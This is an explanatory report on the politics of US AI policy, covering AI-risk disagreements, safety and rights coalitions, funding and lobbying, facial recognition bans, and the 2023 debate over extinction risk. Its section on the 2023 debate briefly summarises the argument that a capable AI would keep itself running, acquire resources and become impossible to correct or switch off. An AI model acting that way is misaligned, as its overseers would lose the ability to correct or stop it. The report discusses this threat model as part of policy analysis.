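Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for exactly where arguments about AI risk diverge. They used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman interview podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. They then paired optimists with pessimists and classified each disagreement as being about present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions or values. They also separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root disagreement were settled.

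One pair was Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

The same pattern held across the debate on extinction. About 40 per cent of root disagreements concerned causes, 26 per cent forecasts, 19 per cent present facts and 11 per cent values. On jobs, forecasts accounted for 48 per cent and causes for 38 per cent. Values made up about a third of disagreements in the debate on AI companions. This was more than Koçak and colleagues expected, but the debate had few speakers and the difference was not statistically significant.

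Disputes about how soon powerful AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe are thus mainly about forecasts and causes, and evidence might eventually narrow them. But the podcast study compared optimists and pessimists about one risk at a time, whereas the safety and rights coalitions argue about which risk deserves attention first. Two people could agree that AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction and that a hiring program is discriminating today, and still disagree about which problem a legislature should deal with first. Stix and Maas (2021) point out in *Bridging the Gap* that people also differ in how much uncertainty they will accept before they favour action.

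Some apparent disagreements arise because people mean different things by AI. Boine observes in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* that the term covers both a program that screens job applications and a chatbot that simulates intimacy, so participants often talk past one another.

People who agree about a danger can still want different remedies. MIRI and Anthropic both think advanced AI could be catastrophic, but MIRI wants governments to halt or strictly limit its development, while Anthropic argues that safety-minded companies should be among those developing it. People who disagree about the dangers can also want the same remedies. Brookings' *Five points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI* found common ground between the Biden and Trump administrations' memos on AI, though the memos differed over equity protections and notices to people affected by AI, which are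 central demands of the rights coalition.

### Open models, liability and licensing

Alliances also change with the policy under discussion. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run or alter it. Many in the safety coalition worry that users can remove the safeguards and that nobody can recall the model once it is public. Companies and investors that benefit from open models oppose restrictions. Some groups concerned with corporate power, including Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also oppose restrictions because open models make people less dependent on a few suppliers.

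The question has divided the safety coalition from one of its donors. Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who made a very large gift to the Future of Life Institute in 2021, says he is no longer closely aligned with it. He fears well-funded lobbying could lead to pressure for a ban on open-source AI, according to Particle.news' *Vitalik Buterin Breaks With Future of Life Institute Over AI Lobbying*.

Liability brings the safety and rights coalitions closer together. Rights groups want injured people to be able to sue. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and major safety funder, includes liability laws among the restrictions he favours, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). A judge can also rule on a chatbot's harm to a child without deciding how likely extinction is. Companies have reason to resist liability, and Issue One says that Meta tried to insert legal immunity from child safety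 and privacy claims into negotiations over a federal bill.

Licensing, under which a company would need government permission to train or release a powerful model, divides people differently again. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a licensing agency to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, and some safety campaigners wanted one too. Free-market economists and left-wing critics of large technology companies both objected that established companies would find it easiest to get a licence.

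These shifts resemble the coalitions of convenience that Ingold and colleagues found in new Swiss policy subsystems, and they make it risky to infer an organisation's coalition from its position on one bill.

### Where the money comes from

The most informative figures come from funders' own accounts and from lobbying disclosures. The funders' accounts include Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025, and the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) covers lobbying on AI, and Issue One covers lobbying by large technology companies.

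| Funder or spender | Period | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2024 | $168 million | Technical AI safety, security and building the field |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351 million | The same |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026, projected | Over $1 billion | The same |
| Future of Life Institute | 2025 | $46.2 million | All spending, including $26.7 million in grants |
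| Humanity AI, a group of ten foundations | Five years from October 2025 | $500 million | AI's effects on the arts, work, democracy, education and security |
| Clients of Washington lobbying firms | 2025 | Almost $130 million | Federal lobbying related to AI |
| 11 technology companies and their main trade associations | January to June 2026 | $41.8 million | Federal lobbying on all subjects |

These sums are not directly comparable. Coefficient Giving, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, spends far more than the technology companies report spending on lobbying, but much of its money pays for research. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to a new organisation that researches how to make AI systems behave as intended. Such grants may influence policy by supplying experts and evidence. Coefficient Giving has also hired someone to lead its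 AI policy work in Washington.

The Future of Life Institute is more directly involved in public campaigning and spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications in 2025. In 2024 it raised only $85,000 from individual and new donors and otherwise drew on its endowment, according to its *Finances* page. In 2025 one donor supplied 99 per cent of its revenue, and its accounts list $45.2 million in grants from the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes the institute's executive director. The institute refuses money from large technology companies and from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence.

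Humanity AI, whose members include the Ford and MacArthur foundations, provides much of the rights coalition's funding. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) describes its aim as reducing wealthy developers' control over the technology. The initiative announced its first $18 million in 2026, and Causeartist's *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good* (2026) lists AI Now, DAIR and the Center for Democracy and Technology among the recipients. Spread evenly over five years, the $500 million comes to $100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Humanity AI also funds much more than AI policy. But foundations sometimes fund more than one side. Packard, another member, gave $450,000 in 2025 and 2026 for international meetings of scientists on AI risk, according to the Packard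 Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*.

Meta spent nearly $6 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet $5.3 million, Anthropic $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. Meta remained the biggest spender among large technology companies in the third quarter, at $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) put the combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million that quarter, using a different counting method from Issue One's.

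Donors to market-oriented think tanks are harder to trace, because American charities do not have to publish most donors' names. Foundations linked to the Koch family have long supported the Mercatus Center, where researchers argue for light regulation of AI, but outsiders cannot tell how much of a general grant goes to that work. Brulle had the same difficulty in his studies of climate funding. The Chamber of Progress names its corporate partners, which include large technology companies.

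Coefficient Giving supports a large part of the safety coalition, and Anthropic lobbies for some safety requirements, so one campaigner for stronger rules was wrong to tell POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". However, companies also have contracts, executives and data that lobbying disclosures do not cover.

Companies have interests on both sides of these debates. Anthropic and OpenAI may believe what they argue, but they also stand to gain from it. Both sell access to frontier models and were preparing for stock-market listings in 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Anthropic lobbies on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Tight controls on chip exports would hold back its Chinese competitors,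 and safety standards would cost it less if they resembled what it already does. OpenAI would gain from a single national law in place of fifty sets of state rules, and from faster data-centre construction.

### Policy fellowships

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which received funding from Open Philanthropy, pays fellows to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In October 2023 Politico reported that some fellows were working on AI policy in offices helping to write the rules. Critics said that a funder worried about extinction was in effect supplying Congress with staff who would draw attention away from discrimination and market power. They also pointed to personal ties between Open Philanthropy and AI companies. Karnofsky had sat on OpenAI's board, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president.

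Horizon replied that it was non-partisan, that it did not tell fellows what to recommend, and that fellows answered to the offices where they worked. Congress has few staff with technical training, so an office without a fellow might depend more on company lobbyists. Politico later reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies had also supported AI fellows in Congress, through a separate programme from the one safety funders paid for.

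The reporting established who paid the fellows but not whether the fellows changed policy. To find out, researchers would need to compare the bills, hearings and votes of offices with fellows against those of similar offices without them. Even then, any difference could reflect prior interest, since an office that asks for an AI fellow was probably already interested in AI.

### Whether safety rules serve incumbents

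Regulatory capture occurs when an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the general argument that companies have more resources than the public, a greater interest in any particular rule, and more knowledge than regulators of a fast-changing technology. In AI, critics add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can afford lawyers, tests and security staff that a start-up or a volunteer project cannot.

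There is evidence of a financial motive. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, joined by Moskovitz and a funder now called Macroscopic, and all three have since been important funders of AI safety. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecasts that the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, will give about $250 million to the field in 2026. A financial stake does not make a safety concern insincere, though. Tallinn has proposed speed limits on AI development and off-switches, which could reduce the value of his own investment.

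The evidence that companies want to avoid rules is better. In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence. The experts feared that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argued in 2025 that companies use safety techniques to fend off oversight. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that five of the 17 people who wrote an article calling for evidence-based AI policy had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect, including Meta.

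The charge fits some rules better than others. A licence that every developer needs would favour companies with large legal departments. A reporting duty that applies only above a high computing threshold falls on the largest developers and exempts most small ones, at least until that much computing power becomes cheap. So far, big companies have had more visible success in keeping federal rules voluntary than in using strict ones against competitors. Lau and colleagues report that the White House reaffirmed a programme of self-policing for frontier developers in September 2026, though that alone does not prove that lobbying was the cause.

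### Proposals to bridge the safety and rights camps

Safety and ethics researchers rarely engage with one another's work. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined more than 6,000 papers and found only fragile links between the two fields. It recommends shared research programmes and conferences. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score papers from both fields on how much they engaged with the other field and integrated its concerns with their own. They classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 acknowledged the other field but did little to integrate its concerns, 59 tried to connect the two, and 32 were confrontational.

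Disengagement may reflect a difference in topic rather than hostility. A paper on fairer credit scoring, for example, may not mention extinction simply because it is about credit scoring. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the two sides share concerns, including transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance. They suggest that researchers start with those. They do not ask either side to give up its philosophy, and they accept that confrontation can be useful when it shows whose evidence officials treat as authoritative.

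Stix and Maas had earlier proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law in which people adopt a common rule without settling why it is right. Such an agreement makes sense when the underlying dispute is unlikely to be resolved soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example of what this can achieve. In AI policy, a safety researcher and a civil rights lawyer might both support independent testing of models, the researcher to detect dangerous abilities and the lawyer to detect discrimination.

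They use historical cases to argue that experts have more influence when they are united. Scientists opposed to missile defences agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, while public quarrels weakened the nanotechnology community in the early 2000s. Their third case, Asilomar, is less encouraging than they suggest, because the biologists there reached agreement partly by leaving out ethics, weapons and most outsiders. A safety and rights alliance could have the same problem if it dropped the topics its members found hardest to discuss.

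Any such agreement would also be harder to maintain over the details of a bill. A testing law limited to frontier models could exclude the much simpler software that employers and police use, while a law covering every automated decision could leave too few specialists to examine the most advanced models.

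## Algorithmic bias and facial recognition, 2017 to 2022

American governments acted on biased software and facial recognition before most of them had anything they called AI policy. They could use existing civil rights laws and rules on police searches without first deciding what to do about AI in general. In 2016, ProPublica reported that a program Florida courts used to predict reoffending wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. New York's city council voted at the end of 2017 to create a task force on the city's own automated decisions. Within two years, other city councils had banned their agencies from using facial recognition.

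### The "Gender Shades" audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of one photograph collection commonly used for such tests and 86.2 per cent of another, so a program could do badly on darker faces and still score well overall. They then assembled a more balanced set, with photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misjudged at most 0.8 per cent of the lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7 per cent of the darker-skinned women. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of audits like this one, notes that the disparities grew when the researchers considered gender and skin colour together.

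The audit tested how well software guessed gender, which is a different task from identifying a suspect by comparing a face with a database of other faces. It could not show how often police software picked the wrong person, but it gave campaigners a striking number and embarrassed the companies into improving their products. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps on gender classification, the task on which auditors had publicly criticised them, and much larger gaps on other tasks.

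These improvements showed that better software can answer the objection that facial recognition is biased, but it also strengthens the objection to surveillance. The AI Now Institute (2023) warned that police could secretly identify everyone in a group, or follow one person through a network of cameras, possibly in breach of the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. Campaigners for bans used both arguments.

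### Why campaigners went to city councils

At House of Representatives committee hearings on facial recognition in 2019, Republicans and Democrats both called for limits, but Congress passed no law. A city council could act alone because it controlled what its police department bought. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) already had a model law for councils, which it had promoted since 2016. The law required police to get a council's approval before acquiring surveillance technology. In 2018 the ACLU ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's facial recognition program, which wrongly matched 28 of them with people who had been arrested.

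San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–1 in May 2019 to bar city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland, California, followed that summer, and Boston in 2020. Most of these bans covered only city government, but Portland, Oregon, extended its ban to private businesses, which can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, according to Akin Gump's *Portland City Council Passes Strongest Ban on Facial Recognition in US*. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counted roughly 18 city bans on police use by the end of 2020 and five more in 2021.

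When the movement began, civil liberties groups already had lawyers, local members and experience of police oversight, which they could apply to a new technology. The first bans passed a year before a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, so the protests that followed his murder cannot explain how the movement began, though they probably helped it spread. Humanity AI's funding came years later, so it cannot explain the movement's origin either.

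Bans on facial recognition did not always stop police from using it. Police told The Markup that the laws had loopholes (*Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans*, 2021). EFF, a digital rights group, warned that broad exemptions could defeat a ban, and praised a requirement that cities log any facial recognition results they received by accident.

### Company pauses and repealed bans

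In June 2020, less than three weeks after Floyd's death, IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its program for a year and later extended the suspension indefinitely, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until Congress regulated it. *Two-Face* (2021) credits the audits for IBM's decision. But "Gender Shades" had been public for more than two years by then, so the protests better explain the timing. The audits may explain why the companies gave up this product in particular. Clearview AI, a start-up with a huge database of faces collected from the internet, kept selling to the police.

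The movement then stalled, which Reuters attributed to rising crime and heavier lobbying by developers (*U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises*, carried by Insurance Journal, 2022). New Orleans, where reported homicides over two years were 67 per cent higher than in the previous two, lifted its ban on police use in July 2022. Virginia replaced a year-old ban on local police use with guidelines that Biometric Update's *Facial recognition moratoriums, bans and un-bans wash across the United States* called mainly subjective. Crime and lobbying rose together, so it is unclear from these reversals which mattered more. In 2023, however, Anchorage, Alaska, banned nearly all use by city government.

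Since then, states have mostly set conditions on police use instead of banning it. In *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, Laperruque (2025), of the Center for Democracy and Technology, counted 12 states with limits on police use in 2022 and 15 at the end of 2024. Montana and Utah, both Republican-led, became the first to require a warrant. Maryland restricted searches to serious crimes and required prosecutors to tell defendants about the searches. California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expired in 2023, and legislators have not replaced it.

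A New Jersey appeals court also ruled that defendants must be told when police have used facial recognition. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false match, won a settlement that requires the police to find other evidence before putting a matched person in a photo line-up.

In December 2025, the Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) counted only 13 states, along with 23 local jurisdictions. The trade group may have used a narrower definition, since Laperruque's total includes New Jersey, where the rule came from a court.

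Local governments are still restricting facial recognition, but Congress has passed nothing. Erie County, New York, banned businesses from using the technology in May 2026, after a disclosure by the supermarket chain Wegmans (Maung, *Erie County, New York, bans businesses from using facial recognition*, 2026). In September 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal and four other Democrats reintroduced a bill to curb federal use (IANS, *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition*, 2026).

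### What state legislators thought about AI

Most early city bans passed where Democrats dominated, so they are weak evidence of whether the parties would divide over AI. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examined that question in state legislatures with a survey and four case studies.

A survey emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 received 129 responses from offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2 per cent. None came from California or Texas. Republicans made up 65 per cent of the sample, compared with 54 per cent of all state legislators. People already interested in AI were probably more likely to answer.

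| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Government should formally regulate AI | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating work | 30% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
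| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |

Overall, 65 per cent of the legislators surveyed thought it better to start regulating AI than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. This is weak evidence of agreement, because the sample had only about 42 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a gap of less than about 18 percentage points would usually not be statistically significant. The large gaps over policing, weapons and formal regulation are more reliable. Legislators from both parties worried about AI in general, but they disagreed over who should control it and over uses that their parties already argued about.

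### Four partisan triggers

Jacobson and colleagues chose their case studies from 19 AI measures that states enacted between 2019 and 2022. Six of these created new regulation. The researchers studied five of the six, treating two Illinois bills as one case, and left out an Alabama law on facial recognition because they could not get enough records.

| Bill | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|
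| Idaho HB 118, 2019 | Public access to documents on software that assesses defendants before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois HB 2557, 2019 | Notice and consent when AI assesses video interviews | Bipartisan |
| Illinois HB 53, 2021 | Reports on applicants' race when AI alone decides who gets an in-person interview | Small group of Republicans opposed |
| Colorado SB 169, 2021 | Insurers must test their use of AI for discrimination and report the results | Party line |
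| Colorado SB 113, 2022 | Pause on new facial recognition for police and schools, with interim rules | Republicans divided |

From these cases and the survey they identified four "partisan triggers", features of a debate that can either set off party conflict or help to avoid it:

- **Problem definition.** Both parties accepted transparency and privacy as problems. Racial discrimination brought existing party arguments about race into the debate.
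- **Policy tools.** Notice and consent were easy to support. Reporting duties and formal regulation revived disagreements about the size of government.
- **Stakeholders.** Business associations facing civil rights groups gave legislators familiar party cues, while academics were acceptable to both sides on specific questions.
- **Policy subsystem.** A bill that legislators regard as being about insurance or policing inherits the party conflicts of that field.

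The Idaho bill shows how a sponsor could avoid these triggers. Courts use pretrial risk assessment software to help decide whether a defendant can go home before trial. Representative Greg Chaney, a Republican, proposed requiring proof that such software is free of bias. At the committee hearing, a fellow legislator denied that the bias existed. A representative of defence lawyers called it "a theoretical potential problem" and said the real injustice was the existing bail system, which favours people with money.

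Chaney and his supporters then changed their argument, objecting that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. Some of the doubters became interested when an ACLU representative described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of an algorithm in Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. The bill now seemed to be less about race or crime and more about government using technology to avoid scrutiny. The committee narrowly approved it. Legislators removed the requirement to prove that the software was unbiased, kept the ban on withholding documents as trade secrets, and passed the bill unanimously.

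One drawback of the new framing was that the law no longer required anyone to fix the bias that had prompted it. Framing was also only one reason the bill passed. The American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail bonds, was central to drafting it. These companies lose business when courts release people without bail, so they had a financial reason to oppose the software. The ACLU and the bail industry were an unlikely pair, similar to the coalitions of convenience that Ingold and colleagues found in Switzerland.

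### Subsystem shopping

Jacobson and colleagues call this kind of manoeuvre subsystem shopping. Unlike venue shopping, it can happen within a single institution, as it did in Colorado, where the legislature considered both bills within about a year.

The fight over the 2021 insurance bill resembled many earlier fights over regulation. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for major changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. The facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, so it did not look like purely a criminal justice measure. Six academics supported it, and an association of police chiefs encouraged a pause on new purchases. The only two witnesses against it came from the Security Industry Association and Clearview AI, which had little experience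 of lobbying. Some Republicans who had spoken against the insurance bill voted for this one, although its restrictions were stricter.

A simpler explanation is that the facial recognition bill restricted government and the insurance bill restricted business, so conservatives can support the first without changing their minds about the second. Across five bills, the triggers also tend to occur together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

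The study also covers only enacted bills, although states introduced nearly 150 AI bills in these years and most failed. If many of the failed bills were also framed around transparency, that framing was less useful than the Idaho case suggests. Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe cases in which party conflict prevented a law, so their study shows how some bills avoided a party fight but not how often the method works.

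### Ethics in the federal government's plans

Federal agencies also discussed discrimination and privacy, but mostly did not say what they would do about them. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 documents from 2016 to 2020, about 2,300 pages in total, that the government had listed on its AI website as key to its strategy. Most came from the executive branch. Drawing on Kingdon's theory, he labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions, events and groups they mentioned. He gave each document equal weight so that the longest did not dominate.

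Innovation appeared in 59 documents and ethics in 57, but innovation was the most frequent theme in 40 and ethics in only 12. Fairness or bias appeared in 41, usually in a long list of concerns. Four solutions made up 53 per cent of those proposed: cooperation, mostly between government and industry; research and adoption; access to data; and a larger technical workforce. Agencies often treated public trust as a way to get people to use AI.

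Scandals had little visible effect. Nearly 96 per cent of the events mentioned concerned matters such as technical advances and competition with other countries, and only ten documents cited a protest, scandal or disaster. Artificial general intelligence came up so rarely that Schiff left it out of his analysis of problems.

He suggests three reasons why ethical concerns seldom became specific policies. Some remedies, such as redistributing wealth or strictly limiting AI as a precaution, went beyond what American officials would accept. Others had no agreed technical method, and federal standards officials said they were unsure whether the science was ready. Agencies also interpreted broad principles to fit their existing duties. For instance, the road safety agency could work on safer vehicles but had no authority over inequality.

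The city bans fit this account because a ban needs no technical standard for fairness and a council has clear authority over its police. But Schiff presents his reasons only as possibilities and has not tested them. He also did all the coding himself. Official strategy papers omit lobbying and private meetings, so they cannot show whether organised groups had pressed for stronger policies and lost.

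### Why the bipartisan opening narrowed

Jacobson and colleagues argue that agreement became harder as AI grew more familiar. Legislators increasingly linked it to issues on which the parties already had positions, and moved from notice and consent to stronger rules. Developers also got better at lobbying. Clearview had been nearly alone in Colorado in 2022, but by the time states took up frontier models, large AI companies were lobbying legislators directly. In 2025, the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name of the federal AI Safety Institute.

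Some of the early agreement may never have been real. Democrats could accept a notice requirement as a first step towards regulation, while Republicans could accept it as an easy way to approve the technology and avoid stricter rules. That disagreement would become visible once somebody proposed the next step, as it did in Illinois in 2021. However, the study's evidence ends in 2022, so its account of the later narrowing is an untested interpretation.

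Some states still passed surveillance restrictions after 2022, including warrant requirements in Montana and Utah. The Vera Institute of Justice's *State-Level Criminal Justice Progress in 2026* reports that five states restricted automated licence-plate readers in 2026, including Kentucky, where the parties share power. Nine states, all led by Democrats, limited cooperation with federal immigration officers.

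## Extinction risk in 2023 and the charge of distraction

Until 2023, human extinction from AI was a specialist concern. By the end of that year, the US Senate majority leader had asked a group of experts to estimate the odds of catastrophe, the president had ordered companies to report on their most powerful models, and Britain had hosted an international summit largely about such risks. Many in the rights coalition thought this attention came at the expense of people AI was already harming.

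### From GPT-4 to the one-sentence statement

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had set out the main argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises it in steps. People find it hard to specify what they want a machine to do. Almost any goal gives a capable system reason to keep itself running and to acquire resources. If such a system became far more intelligent than its makers, they might be unable to correct it or switch it off. A person could also cause a catastrophe by using AI to make a biological weapon.

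OpenAI released its GPT-4 model on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) reports that the letter had nearly 34,000 signatures by December, including those of the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most respected researchers in the field, left Google, mainly to criticise the industry freely.

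On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes it: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement was much easier for companies to support than the March letter, which had asked laboratories to stop what they were doing, because it called for no specific action.

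### Who was invited, and which risks they discussed

In June, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, announced a series of "AI Insight Forums" to prepare senators for legislation. He and three colleagues, two of them Republicans, held nine forums between September and December, all behind closed doors. The table is based on Miller's record.

| Date in 2023 | Subject | Guests | Other senators recorded |
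|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | General | 22, about 60 per cent from prominent technology companies | More than 65, including the hosts |
| 24 October | Innovation | 21, including investors, the NAACP and the Future of Life Institute | At least 3 |
| 1 November | Work | 15, including five union leaders | Not listed |
| 1 November | High-impact uses, such as lending, hiring and facial recognition | 16, including civil rights groups and Clearview AI | Not listed |
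| 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18, including voting-rights groups, Meta and Google | 11 over both forums that day |
| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16, including consumer groups and trade associations | As above |
| 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19, including unions, publishers and film studios | 5 |
| 6 December | Risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios" | 17, including safety researchers, AI companies and investors | 2 |
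| 6 December | National security | 21, many from technology and defence companies | 5 |

The first forum covered national security, privacy, bias and jobs, according to FedScoop's *Sen. Schumer’s first AI insight forum focuses on 2024 election, federal regulators*. Schumer asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023) reported that the senators in the audience could not ask questions or make remarks. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who attended, called closed sessions for technology giants a terrible precedent.

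Extinction did not get its own forum until the last day. Schumer opened it by giving each guest thirty seconds to state a "p(doom)", the probability that advanced AI ends in disaster, and a matching "p(hope)". Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a double-digit figure. Russell refused to treat the question as a forecast because people could still decide what happened. He told Miller that the guests who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. Russell is a committed advocate recalling a private meeting, but if he is right, most of the business people there were downplaying the danger.

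President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, and both coalitions had influenced its ideas. Reflecting the safety coalition's concerns, it required reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models". Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) describes these as broadly capable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order also addressed the other coalition's concerns. Its opening paragraph warns of fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023), and a later passage calls for standards against unlawful discrimination, including in the justice system (Code of Federal Regulations, *EO 14110*, 2024). Alondra Nelson, who had led work on a White House "Blueprint for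 an AI Bill of Rights" in 2022, regarded the order as part of the same effort.

Two days after Biden signed the order, ministers, executives and researchers met at Bletchley Park in England. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit day one agenda* (2023) gave a limit of around 100 people, split roughly among cabinet ministers, company heads, academics and civil society. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) attendance list names 27 visiting governments, including China. It also lists the Center for AI Safety and Open Philanthropy from one camp, and the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, from the other.

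Rights groups attended the summit, but their concerns took up less of the programme. Three of the four discussions of risk dealt separately with misuse of frontier models, unpredictable jumps in ability, and loss of control. The fourth covered election disruption, bias, crime and global inequality. The chairs' summaries, in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), are cautious about extinction. The loss-of-control group concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that there was too little evidence to rule out such a risk from future models. It thought a pause in some frontier development might be suitable. The fourth group adopted the language of the other three and called AI an "existential threat" to democracy and civil rights.

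### Why governments responded in 2023

The launch of GPT-4 was not a typical focusing event, since Birkland's theory was about accidents and disasters, which have victims. The launch showed what the technology could do, and it came less than four months after ChatGPT had introduced the public to chatbots. This largely explains why governments took up AI in 2023. It does not explain why they discussed extinction, since people would more readily associate a machine that writes fluently with job losses and fake news.

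The safety coalition's long preparation helps to explain why extinction risk reached the policy agenda in 2023. Open Philanthropy had paid for much of the field's growth, so when officials began asking questions, researchers could answer them and had proposals ready, such as testing models for dangerous abilities. Safety funders had also helped to place policy fellows in Congress. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream was ready before the window opened. But many of the same people and ideas had been available in 2020, when federal strategy papers barely mentioned them.

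The scientists' standing also changed how officials heard the warning. Hinton and Bengio had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for methods on which modern AI depends, and Hinton had given up a job to speak. The biologists at Asilomar had similar authority when they warned about their own experiments. But the AI scientists' standing did not always get them what they asked for. Bengio and Russell signed the pause letter, and no government imposed a pause.

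Company support is a better guide to what governments did. Seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July and eight more in September, and the British and American governments announced institutes to test models. The leading laboratories could accept these measures. Licensing, which Altman had proposed to a Senate subcommittee in May, was not adopted. On this reading, the companies affected how governments responded more than whether they responded.

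These explanations are hard to separate because GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's departure and the statement all came within eleven weeks. The 2020 comparison at least rules out the safety coalition's efforts as the only explanation, and GPT-4 alone would probably have produced a debate with less discussion of extinction.

### The distraction argument

In June the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes their view that "fearmongering" about extinction was not constructive. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two critics of the AI industry, wrote in *Scientific American* that policy should rest on sound research, and that too much published work came from corporate laboratories or industry-funded academics. Timnit Gebru, Buolamwini's co-author on "Gender Shades", saw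 talk of extinction as a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies.

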